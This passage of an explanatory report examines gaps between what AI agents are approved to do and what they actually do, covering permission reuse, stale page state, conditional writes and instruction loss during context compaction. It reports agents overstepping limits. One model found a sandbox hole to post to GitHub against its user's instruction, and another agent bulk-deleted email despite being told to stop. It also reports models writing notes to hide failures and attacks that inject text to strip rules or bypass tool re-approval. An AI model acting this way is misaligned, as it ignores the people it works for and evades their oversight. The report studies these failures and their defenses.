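| Scope: an approved test command read a file outside its apparent range | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arguments: an approved commit included the scratch notes | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Delegation: a helper agent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Session: a later session used an earlier session's permission | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool: the agent used a different tool for network access | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
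| Tool: the command's name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | not tested |
| Description: the text for the approver didn't name the file | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token eliminated the delegation failures because the helper agent has its own identifier, which didn't match. It also stopped the session failures, but the test had to use an invented identifier for the earlier session because Claude Code's standing permissions don't record one. In six further live runs, three for delegation and three for sessions, the token blocked every attempt. None of the runs finished its task, and Wang didn't test whether the token would let a properly authorised helper through.

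Requiring an exact match made no difference to the scope failures and almost no difference to the argument failures. The one commit it blocked had a second, harmless command attached, so the text no longer matched exactly. In the other eight, every field of the call matched the permission, so a stricter comparison of the same fields would have found nothing either.

Wang planted the hook and the other traps, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary repositories. All of the tests used a single model in one product, and summaries of earlier sessions leaked into the runs. The permissions were set in advance, so no person made a decision in any run. Whether the commit exceeded its permission depends on Wang's own rule that a permission covers only what its text names. A developer who had installed the hook deliberately might say that the commit did what it should. The experiment still shows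 that an exact match between the approved and executed command isn't enough to determine what the command will change.

The hook was installed before the permission was given, so nothing changed between check and use, and comparing the repository before and after approval would have found no difference. As with the summary that left out the bank account, the check did not cover what went wrong. If a colleague had installed the hook after the approval, the same commit would have been a check–use gap. In both cases, the approver needs to know what the command will change as well as its text.

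### Comparing approved and actual changes

*Beyond Approved Actions* also describes EffectMatch, a system in which an approval is a list of permitted changes. EffectMatch compares this list with the changes that the action actually makes. Where it can, it does this before those changes become permanent.

Suppose an agent has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid in a database. The approved outcome $A$ contains one change:

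$$A=\{\text{invoice 4711: pending}\rightarrow\text{paid}\}$$

The database also has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, and this one adds a notification. EffectMatch executes the update inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It collects the actual changes $E$ from records kept by the database:

$$E=\{\text{invoice 4711: pending}\rightarrow\text{paid},\ \text{new notification}\}$$

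The two lists differ, so EffectMatch cancels the whole transaction, even though the database reported success. It also saves the rejection so that later steps don't proceed as if the invoice were paid. If it can't confirm that it has detected every relevant change, it treats the result as unknown and doesn't accept it.

Someone other than the agent has to supply $A$. If the agent wrote the list from its own tool call, the comparison would only show that the agent agreed with itself. For 12 business tasks and three database tasks, the researchers worked out the approved outcomes in advance from the request, the starting data and the business rules. They then introduced faults such as missing writes, altered values and extra changes. EffectMatch rejected all 144 wrong results and accepted all 45 correct runs. When only the comparison was switched off, all 144 wrong results were accepted.

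The largest test covered 206 tasks, each run three times. EffectMatch kept all 618 clean runs and committed none of the incorrect results that the testers created by dropping or repeating a write. When the tools ran directly, dropping a write led to a wrong saved result in 354 of 618 runs. A simpler safeguard, which discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error, still let through 138 of those wrong results and threw away 21 correct runs that had recovered from an error. The approved outcome for each task was the saved result of an earlier clean run, so the test shows that the comparison works when the right answer is available. Real approvals are often harder because the approver has to work out the right answer.

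A smaller test used live agents, with six tasks and three agent set-ups. Of 54 runs with EffectMatch, 51 saved the correct result the first time. The other three succeeded on a retry, after the researchers fixed how one set-up ended its runs. In the shopping task, the comparison had to ignore the identifiers of new cart items, because the shop assigns them only when it creates the items. Reviewers of a Terraform plan face the same limit with values marked "known after apply".

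The added time is small next to a model call. On 18 of the business tasks, EffectMatch typically added about a millisecond. A stricter database check, which looks for ways changes could go undetected, raised the time for a test operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. The main burden is specifying outcomes. If the notification in the invoice example is legitimate, someone has to know about the trigger and add the notification to the approved list, or EffectMatch will keep cancelling a valid update.

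A similar method might have caught the scratch notes. The software could make the commit in a disposable copy of the repository and show the approver which files the commit contains. Once approved, that same commit would be moved into the real repository without running the hook again. Wang suggests inspecting what existing hooks would do before granting permission but didn't build or test this. A trial run would also need isolation, because a hook can send a message or change another system while it runs.

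Many services can't hold an action for inspection before it takes effect. A bank, for example, may offer no draft of a transfer that software can check and then confirm. If EffectMatch controls the only route to such a service, it can build the request directly from the approved outcome, so that the agent can't add anything, and then read back what happened. With less control, it can only restrict the request and examine whatever evidence is available afterwards. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 cases in which a title had changed and blocked the next step, but the changed titles stayed in place. If a payment goes wrong in this way, EffectMatch can stop the agent from acting on it further, but getting the money back is a new action that needs its own approval.

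## Checking the world again just before acting

A binding keeps a tool call from changing after its approval, but the page it acts on can still change. If the price of a ticket changes after the approval, the agent's planned click on "Buy" can buy it at a price nobody accepted. Software can check the page again just before it clicks. This helps more if the check and the click happen as a single step, because otherwise the page can change between them.

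### Pages that change while the model thinks

Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning step of a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 during ten desktop tasks. The average time from screenshot to action was 6.5 seconds, and the longest was 13.2 seconds.

Newer models still have this problem. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents on 100 small games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra won 9% of the games at normal speed and 75% when the games paused while it was thinking. With much less reasoning, it still won only 8% at normal speed. The games are designed to move, so the 9% is a poor guide to ordinary websites, but the delay accounts for the difference between 9% and 75%.

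To test agents on web pages, Jiang and colleagues made a benchmark called DynWeb. It has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule, and they used five real websites alongside it. The changes are of three kinds:

- The layout changes. An agent plans to click a link to an article, and a subscription pop-up then covers the link, with its own button in the same place.
- The data change. An agent has instructions to buy a plane ticket for up to $600. It sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks.
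- Something expires. An agent reads a one-time login code and submits it after the code has run out.

The cases on real websites involved rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that other people were editing. Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. Every agent failed every case with changing data or an expiring state, and seven failed the layout cases too. Some cases are so strict that a person could easily fail them. For example, an agent asked for Apple's share price fails if the quote moves before it answers. The benchmark also records whether an action went wrong but not how much harm followed.

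The three agents that passed the layout cases choose a page element, such as the link with a particular identifier, and the browser clicks that element even if it has moved. If the element is gone, the click usually fails. The other agents choose a point on the screen, and the browser clicks whatever is there. One of them, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still clicks by coordinates, so it failed along with the agents that work from screenshots.

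Clicking on elements doesn't help with the plane ticket, because the "Buy" button is the same element in the same place and only the price beside it has changed. The agent's reason for clicking no longer holds, but this can't be detected from the click itself.

### A check between planning and clicking

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, *pre-execution validation*, works as follows:

1. When the agent captures the page, software attaches two monitoring tools that browsers already provide. One, MutationObserver, records new or missing elements, changed text and changes to selected properties, such as where a link leads or whether a button works. The other, ResizeObserver, records changes in the size of visible elements.
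2. Both tools keep recording while the model chooses an action.
3. Immediately before the action, the software reads the records.
4. If there are none, the browser carries out the action. If there are any, the software cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

They added this validation to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. None of the 140 runs failed with validation on. When they instead added a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions, all 14 cases still failed. A warning can't help much when the model has no newer view of the page. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

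Jiang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. The page changes in all 14 cases, so software that cancelled every action would have had the same perfect score. They acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates will cause unnecessary stops.

A rough calculation suggests how serious this could be. If recorded changes arrive at random, $\lambda$ per second on average, and the model takes $R$ seconds to respond, the probability that nothing changes during the call is $e^{-\lambda R}$. With a change every five seconds on average and a ten-second model call, only 14% of actions would go ahead. With a change every two seconds, fewer than 1% would. On a page of live share prices, the agent could hardly ever click. A practical version would have to watch only the target and the values the decision depended on, and somebody would have to specify those values.

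Xu built a similar check for desktop agents. It takes a second screenshot just before the action, compares it with the first around the click target and across the whole screen, and looks for new windows with suspicious titles. It stopped all 180 test actions where the change was visible and took less than 0.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The thresholds also suit a desktop where little changes. The check stops the agent if more than 0.2% of the screen changes outside the target area, and a small banner in the tests changed 1.1%, so an advertisement of that size would presumably stop the agent too.

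The check almost never caught changes that left the page looking the same, such as a button that looks identical but sends the order elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues' method can detect some of these because it monitors the page's structure. But it can't detect a price change on the airline's server that hasn't yet appeared on the page. Only the airline's system can compare the order with the current price.

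### Five remedies, strongest first

For the ticket, a designer has five options:

| Remedy | What the agent's software does | What the airline's system must do |
|---|---|---|
| One atomic operation | Sends "buy at $600 or less" | Compare the limit with the current price as part of the sale |
| Conditional write | Sends "buy if the fare record is still version 17" | Keep version numbers and refuse a mismatch |
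| Lock or reservation | Holds a seat at $500, then pays | Keep the seat and price for the agent |
| Re-read | Loads the price again, then buys | Supply the current price |
| Shorter window | Uses a faster model or fewer steps | Nothing |

The first three can close the gap, but only if the other system supports them. The last two work with almost any website but leave some time between the check and the purchase. Pre-execution validation rereads the state before acting, and the fused tools in TOCTOU-Bench only shorten the gap.

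A conditional write is easiest to see in a database. In an example from *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, an agent reads the record of a data snapshot, version 17, which has passed validation. It decides to promote the snapshot, which makes it the one that other programs use. The write could look like this:

```
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 52 AND version = 17;
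```

The database compares the version and makes the change in one step. If the snapshot fails validation in the meantime, the record becomes version 18, no row matches, and the database changes nothing. It reports zero updated rows rather than an error, so the agent's software has to treat that result as a refusal.

A version number can't distinguish between important and unimportant changes. If a routine audit updates a counter in the record, the version also becomes 18, and the database refuses a promotion that would have been fine. The alternative is to replace the version with the facts that matter:

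```
WHERE id = 52 AND validation = 'PASSED'
 AND promoted = false;
```

This is the first remedy in the table, because the database now applies the rule itself to the current data.

The study's forced-change tests compared these methods with the re-read described earlier, on 16 kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The forced change was harmful in 45.5% of trials and harmless in another 45.5%.

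| Method | Unsafe writes | Needless refusals | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if the version matches | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the facts still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, read, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The lock completed the most operations partly because it made the other program wait. For example, the agent promotes a snapshot while it is still valid, and the snapshot fails validation after the lock ends. The agent did nothing wrong, but someone now has to withdraw a bad snapshot that is already in use. Speed was no reason to prefer the re-read, since every method typically took less than a millisecond.

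Conditions on facts look best in the table, but they cover only the facts someone thought to include. In five further tests, the harmful change was one the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval. The conditions let all five kinds of unsafe write through, while the version check stopped three because the record had changed. A version check may be the better choice for a rare and irreversible action, because a needless refusal does little harm there. Users of a busy system would soon look for ways around it if it refused most harmless operations.

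Models sometimes miscopy version numbers. If a model wrote 18 by mistake, its number could match a record that a harmful change had just raised to version 18. When the database used the model's number instead of the one the software had recorded, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

Web services have a standard way to do the same thing. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, describe requests that carry a condition for the server to test first, partly to stop one program from overwriting another's changes. According to *S-Bus* (2026), this mechanism has existed since 1999. To update a supplier's record, software can send:

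```
PUT /suppliers/3107
If-Match: "17"
```

If the record is now at version 18, the server returns error 412, "Precondition Failed", and changes nothing. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control*, a standard for software in the Welsh health service, requires servers to do this and to reject any update that arrives without a version, so an agent's update fails if its developer forgot to include the condition. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents that uses a digest of a file's previous contents as the version, so nobody has to maintain a counter.

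Browsers offer nothing like this for clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit a click with a condition, such as that the button is the same one and hasn't moved, so that the browser clicks only if the condition still holds. They also suggest briefly freezing the part of the page around the target.

A lock can be as safe as a conditional write, but only if it lasts long enough and every other program respects it. Locks work poorly for an agent that thinks for ten seconds or waits four hours for approval, because everyone else has to wait too. A reservation is less disruptive because it covers a single seat or sum of money, but it normally expires, and the agent may not act in time.

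### When the deciding fact is somewhere else

A condition on one record doesn't protect a decision that also depends on another. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent refunding £80 on an order, within a limit of £100. The order and the limit are stored in different systems. In each of 100 test runs, the limit fell below £80 after the agent's last check. The software then sent the refund on condition that the order's version was unchanged. The order hadn't changed, so all 100 refunds went through. When the condition also covered the version of the limit, the target system rejected all 100. The runs repeat one scripted sequence, so they demonstrate the flaw but don't measure how common it is.

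If the refund service can't see the limit's version, Lyu and colleagues recommend a reservation or something equivalent. For example, the agent's software could reserve £80 of the limit before sending the refund. If neither is available, the gap stays open, and they advise blocking irreversible actions.

Even within one database, the other programs may have to change. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* includes a test in which an agent deletes a file that is safe to delete only if nothing refers to it. Adding the condition "and no references exist" to the deletion worked when the reference was already there. It failed in all 100 trials where another program was adding a reference at the same moment, because the deletion used a view of the data taken before the reference became visible. When both programs locked the file's record first, none of 100 trials went wrong. This fix fails if the program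 that adds references skips the lock.

The software also needs a record of what the agent relied on, because a conditional write can't cover a file that is missing from that record. S-Bus reconstructs the record from an agent's web requests and uses it to check versions before a write. But *CoAgent* (2026) reports that, on a set of coding tasks, S-Bus missed 74% of what the agents read.

### Why a smaller window is not a closed one

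Many systems will never support conditional writes. One alternative is to try to make the window between check and use too short for anyone to exploit. Computer-security researchers tried a version of this in 2004 with the file race, in which a program calls access() to check a user's rights to a file and then open() to open it.

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, first proved that no sequence of such calls is safe against an attacker who can always act between them. A certain fix needs an operation that checks the file and takes hold of it in one step. They then asked what happens if the attacker only sometimes acts in time. In their scheme, the program calls access() and open(), repeats the pair $k$ more times, and confirms that open() reaches the same file every time. To fool it, an attacker has to switch files between every two neighbouring calls. There are $2k+2$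 calls and therefore $2k+1$ gaps. If the attacker wins each race with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of winning them all is about

$$p^{\,2k+1}$$

In the paper's own tests, an attack on a single race succeeded in about 12% of a million attempts on a machine with two processors, but almost never on ordinary single-processor machines. If the attacker wins each race with probability $p=0.1$, the recommended $k=7$ rounds of checking force them to win 15 races, which has a probability of $10^{-15}$.

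A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke the scheme in a paper also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. At $k=7$, their attack succeeded in 92% to 100% of trials, depending on the operating system. It succeeded in 22% to 100% of trials at $k=100$, and in 83% at $k=1000$, which was tested on one system. Under Dean and Hu's formula, the $k=1000$ result implies that the attacker had about a 99.99% chance of winning each race.

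The arithmetic was right, but $p$ had been measured for one attack and could be different for another. Borisov and colleagues found a way to slow the program down at each call and to tell when each call began. The same method worked on every race, so the races weren't independent and adding more gave little extra protection. Dean and Hu had recognised that an attacker who could synchronise with the program would be dangerous and had recommended random delays, but the attack worked despite them.

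Repeated verdicts from a single AI judge have a similar weakness, since whatever misleads the judge once tends to mislead it again. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues later tried to repair the repeated-check approach for file races in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (2008). Borisov and colleagues recommended a method that doesn't depend on chance, in which a helper process gives up its elevated privileges, opens the file as the ordinary user and passes the open file back. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, which was longer than Dean and Hu's scheme took at $k=7$ but about a third of the time it took at $k=100$.

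Jiang and colleagues' pre-execution validation leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. They tested it with page changes timed to hit that interval. Two of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the change came at a fixed time, and 3 of 1,000 when it came at random times. At a 0.2% success rate, an attacker who can try 1,000 times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The low rate also depends on the attacker not knowing when the model will finish planning. Jiang and colleagues simplify by assuming that planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of $d$ seconds, and that $w$ seconds remain after the check. The best-timed attempt then succeeds with probability $w/d$, as long as $w$ is smaller than $d$. With $w=0.13$ and $d=5$, this is 2.6%, about ten times the rate they measured. If planning times varied by less than 0.13 seconds, a well-timed attempt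 would always succeed. Jiang and colleagues call exploitation impractical. This is fair for the attempts they tested but, like Dean and Hu's $p$, it is weak evidence about a better attacker.

Shortening the window is much more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. If changes arrive at random, cutting the window from 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds makes a change during it about 77 times less likely. That may be enough for an agent that files documents in a shared folder. For payments or deletions, where someone could profit from the timing or a mistake is permanent, the last comparison has to be part of the action itself.

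### Stopping, replanning and retrying

When a late check finds a change, the software has to decide what to do with the planned action. Jiang and colleagues' version always stops and alerts the user, which is simple but wasteful if most changes are harmless. Lyu and colleagues distinguish four responses to changes in the refund example:

- Keep the plan if the limit falls from £100 to £90, because £80 is still allowed.
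- Refresh the details if the customer's display name changes.
- Replan if a correction shows that the product wasn't defective. The refund no longer has a reason, but the customer may still need help.
- Block the refund if the limit falls to £50, or if someone else has already paid it.

One system records the conditions behind each planned action and rechecks only those that a change affects. In 210,000 runs, it always chose the intended response. A simpler method that replanned after every version change also prevented every invalid action, but it discarded all 84,000 plans that were still valid. The runs repeat only 15 situations, and the developers' own rules defined the right answers, so the experiment shows that the software follows its rules but not that a team will write the right ones. When the testers randomly left out the link to the one decisive condition 10% of the time, about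 10% of the invalid actions went through.

Always replanning just before acting would make such rules unnecessary. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) reports that this requires an extra model call for every protected action, which typically took 0.6 seconds in its tests. But the world can change during that call too, so the new plan still needs a final check. The new plan is also a new sample from the model, so it needs its own approval.

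*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes keeping every intermediate result whose inputs haven't changed and redoing the rest, so that a long task doesn't have to start over. If an agent has compared ten hotels and one flight has changed, the hotel comparison is still valid unless it depended on the flight's arrival time. This again requires a complete record of what each result depended on.

Agents don't always respond sensibly to a refusal. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of agents in changing environments, found that models often kept to the old plan and called the same tools again with similar arguments, without checking what had changed. With a conditional write, these retries are safe but useless because, as http.dev's *If-Match* explains, resending a request with the old version number fails the same way every time. The software has to fetch the current record and apply the change to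 it.

The content of the refusal message greatly affects how often a model retries. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measured how often four small models retried after the database had blocked an action that was no longer safe in any form. When the message reported only that the version had changed and included an out-of-date copy of the record, the models retried 48% of the time. Attaching the current record instead lowered this to 27%. Adding that a required condition had failed lowered it to 5%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%. None of these retries could do damage, because the database would have refused them too, but each one uses a model call and may send another request to a tired approver.

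Even a well-informed agent can get stuck in a loop if information expires before the agent can use it. Suppose a login code is valid for 30 seconds, and the agent needs ten seconds each to read the code, return to the login page, type the code and submit it. The code expires before the agent submits it. Requesting a new code restarts the process, so the agent never logs in, and the website may lock the account after several failures. Pre-execution validation can stop the agent from submitting an expired code, but the agent is still too slow to log in.

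A pipeline therefore needs a limit on attempts, after which it stops and asks a person. Doing the slow work first also helps. The agent can fill in the rest of the form before it requests the code, and ordinary software can then copy the code across without calling the model between steps. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own scripts, its success rate over all the games rose from 9% to 31%. In the moving-keyboard game, a script found the keys on the screen and clicked them within 0.2 seconds. A script this fast acts without further judgment from the model, so it needs its own condition for stopping, such as a web address that doesn't match the site where the user wanted to log in.

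*Atomix* (2026) points out a limit to all such late checks. They can detect that some planned writes are out of date, but an agent working on several branches of a plan also needs a rule for when an irreversible action may take effect outside the system. If the agent books a flight on one branch and then chooses another branch, the user is left with a ticket for an abandoned trip, even if the price was correct and the seat was available when the agent booked it.

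## Keeping instructions, memory and tool definitions as they were checked

A check just before purchase can confirm that a ticket still costs $500, but not that the agent still has the user's instruction to ask before buying. That instruction is part of the agent's context, which changes at nearly every step. A test showing that an agent asks before it deletes anything applies to one model with particular instructions, tools and notes, and the same model may behave differently with different ones.

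Changing one sentence in a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, can change how an agent behaves. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, ran two small open-weight models on simulated office and coding tasks with two versions of a system prompt. One contained the sentence "Some actions need approval." The other had a sentence limiting this to actions named in the rules or the user's request. With the second version, agents asked for approval they didn't need in 112 of 1,920 runs, down from 278. Requests for approvals that the rules did require hardly changed. The edit was an improvement, but measurements of the agent taken before it would no longer have been accurate.

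During a run, the context can change in several ways:

- Software replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space.
- The agent loads notes that it wrote in earlier sessions.
- Tools return new results, some of which contain instructions.
- The operator edits the system prompt.
- A supplier rewrites a tool's description, or a colleague edits the file that lists the tools.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that followed a project's public instructions instead of its user's. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the project told contributors to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on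 long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the conversation, a step called *compaction*. Yue says the agent lost the instruction during this step. A screenshot shows it running commands to delete old mail in bulk. Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer.

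Yue offered this explanation but wasn't sure it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction found in the agent's files, but may have missed one. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent didn't follow three new ones. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model in time. Whatever the reason, a stop button should act on the software that runs the agent, because that software can end the run whatever the model does.

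*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and had an instruction like Yue's. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to carry on. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

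Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the instruction. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 ended in a deletion (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they aren't 100 independent trials, but the difference is large.

Repeating the instruction just after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. This may not always have worked because compaction could also change the task. One summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, so the repeated instruction would have contradicted the task.

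### How often summaries lose a rule

Estimates of how often summaries keep instructions vary widely. In a larger test, Wang and colleagues put one of 15 rules into the first message of a conversation about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents and found that summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints users had given.

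The results differ partly because many of the conversations in the first study were separate chats joined together, so the rule had little to do with most of the text. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of them. The two studies also used different models and judges. The real sessions are probably the better guide for ordinary coding work.

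Even there, some kinds of constraint were lost far more often than others. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Most safety rules belong to the last two groups. Salle and colleagues suggest that models drop these rules from summaries because the task can continue without them.

The loss also builds up over a run. In a test where agents had to rebuild existing programs, the task came with three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two, although the models were specifically asked to include lasting constraints. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.5 of the three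 rules, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.7.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got about the same task scores whether the software compacted early and often or late and rarely, so a team that judges its compaction by task scores could miss the loss of every rule. The study doesn't show that losing the rules made agents cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) has better evidence of cause and effect. Seven models worked on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a $100 spending limit and a later request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back into the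 same summary.

Whether an agent breaks the rules can depend more on which model writes the summary than on which agent reads it. In a test with 15 runs per combination of summary writer and agent, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules in 93% of runs after reading its own summaries, but in 13% after reading GLM-5.1's. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek-V4's. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should therefore repeat the agent's safety tests, even though the agent hasn't changed.

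Chen deliberately made the summaries short, so 30% is not a typical rate. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the models broke them in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, 23% survived and the models broke them in 28% of runs. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one company, but by only 6 points for things models learn in training to refuse, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A test that uses only obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

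An attacker can make the rules more likely to be lost by adding text to a document the agent reads, asking the summariser to leave them out. The first wording Chen tried failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Chen then searched over several wordings and found one after which the model broke the rules in 65% of runs.

### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also add a permission that doesn't exist. In one of Chu's simulated tasks, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary stated that the manager had approved the change, subject to a maintenance window. The agent then renamed the folder in two of four runs, but in none of four runs where Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler.

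Chu found false permissions in only 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, though the true rates may be higher because a program chose which summaries to examine closely. But long runs have many summaries. If each has an independent 1.3% chance of containing a false permission, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 23%.

In two sets of tests, agents given a false permission took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs, compared with 7 of 120 when filler replaced the permission. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and in a later set the filler produced a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. Agents that still had the full history took such actions in none of 120 runs in the first two sets and 4 of 48 in the later one.

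Chu also cites an OpenAI report on summaries in which models wrote themselves instructions to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries that one model wrote during training and 0.27% of those that another wrote. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions and its messages to the user would miss such instructions until the agent followed them.

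Memory carried over from earlier sessions has the same weakness and lasts longer. Chu describes work by Cerruti and colleagues in which models wrote memories that gave false authority to unauthorised requests, and other models then acted on them. Chu also describes a study by Zhan and colleagues in which attaching information about authority to memories sharply reduced unauthorised actions. That information should come from the approval system, because a note that reads "the manager approved this" may be wrong or out of date.

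### A configuration approved once

The code editor Cursor can connect its AI agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol. A configuration file in the project lists the servers that supply these tools and the commands that start them. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, reported a flaw in how Cursor handled approval of these entries. As MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes it, an attack could go like this:

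1. Someone who can edit a shared code repository adds a harmless server to the file.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the server.
3. The attacker replaces the harmless command with a malicious one.
4. Cursor runs the new command on the colleague's computer without a warning or a new request for approval.

The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. The title of the advisory, CIRCL's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), identifies the missing step, a second approval after a change. Like the path name in the file race, the approved entry could stay in place while its contents changed.

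The general remedy is to store a digest of the approved tool definition, check it against the current definition each time the agent loads the tool, and ask for approval again if the definition has changed. The digest should cover everything the model reads about the tool, including its description and parameters, as well as the command or address the software uses to reach it. A reworded description can change an agent's behaviour even when no attacker is involved, because the model uses descriptions to decide which tool to call.

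This doesn't close the update gap that Kan and colleagues described, in which a tool's code changes but its definition doesn't. The digest can include a local tool's program files, but if a tool runs on a supplier's server, the customer usually can't inspect its code.

Each change also means another approval request, so it helps to show only what changed and to have the operator test routine updates before they reach users.

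### What to keep fixed and what to check again

The obvious safeguard would be to freeze the whole context after the check, but then the agent couldn't work. If $C_n$ is the context after $n$ steps, $a_n$ is the model's next output and $o_n$ is what the tool returns, then

$$C_{n+1}=C_n+a_n+o_n$$

where the plus signs mean that the software adds the new text at the end. A digest of the whole context therefore changes at every step, and a pipeline that required a match would stop the agent before it could use its first result. The context can't keep growing either, because every model has a limit on how much it can read. According to Salle and colleagues, agent software usually compacts at 90% to 95% of that limit.

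The designer therefore has to decide which parts must stay the same. The most important rules are safest outside the context, in code that runs before every action. If the mail system blocks every deletion that lacks a recorded approval, the inbox is safe even if the agent loses its instructions. Rashidi describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport, which cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming nobody had tampered with the enforcement software.

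However, code can't make up for a badly written rule. Rashidi also describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, 69% to 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. A short list of permitted actions is usually safer, though it blocks more legitimate work. Code can enforce a spending limit or a list of email domains, but vague instructions such as "don't delete anything I might miss" are hard to enforce this way.

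Rules that have to stay in the context need protection from compaction. Chen tested a method called Constraint Pinning, which stores the rules separately and puts them back word for word after each summary. This added about 47 tokens per compaction, and in the main tests the models then broke no rules. They also completed 99% of permitted actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Some frameworks always preserve the system prompt, and rules placed there survived equally well. When the rules were in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool result, compaction raised violations by 33 to 50 percentage points.

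Pinning sometimes failed when the agent's recent context included a fake operator message withdrawing the rules. The models then broke the rules in 17% of runs, or 10% when a label said that nothing in the conversation could override them. Real rule changes therefore have to come through a separate channel that documents and tools can't write to.

Rules must also be identified before software can pin them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, list any lasting constraints and add the list to the summary. This kept more than 90% of constraints in all three of their main settings and took at most 13 seconds for a context of 100,000 tokens. Because the model reads only user messages, it would miss a rule in a company policy that the agent opened with a tool. The system also needs a way to remove a rule from the list when the user changes their mind.

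After each compaction, a program can confirm by text comparison that the pinned rules are still there word for word. Checking whether a paraphrase has kept a rule is less reliable. When Chen used three models as judges for this, pairs of them agreed on 62% to 83% of cases, and one judge labelled every rule as lost.

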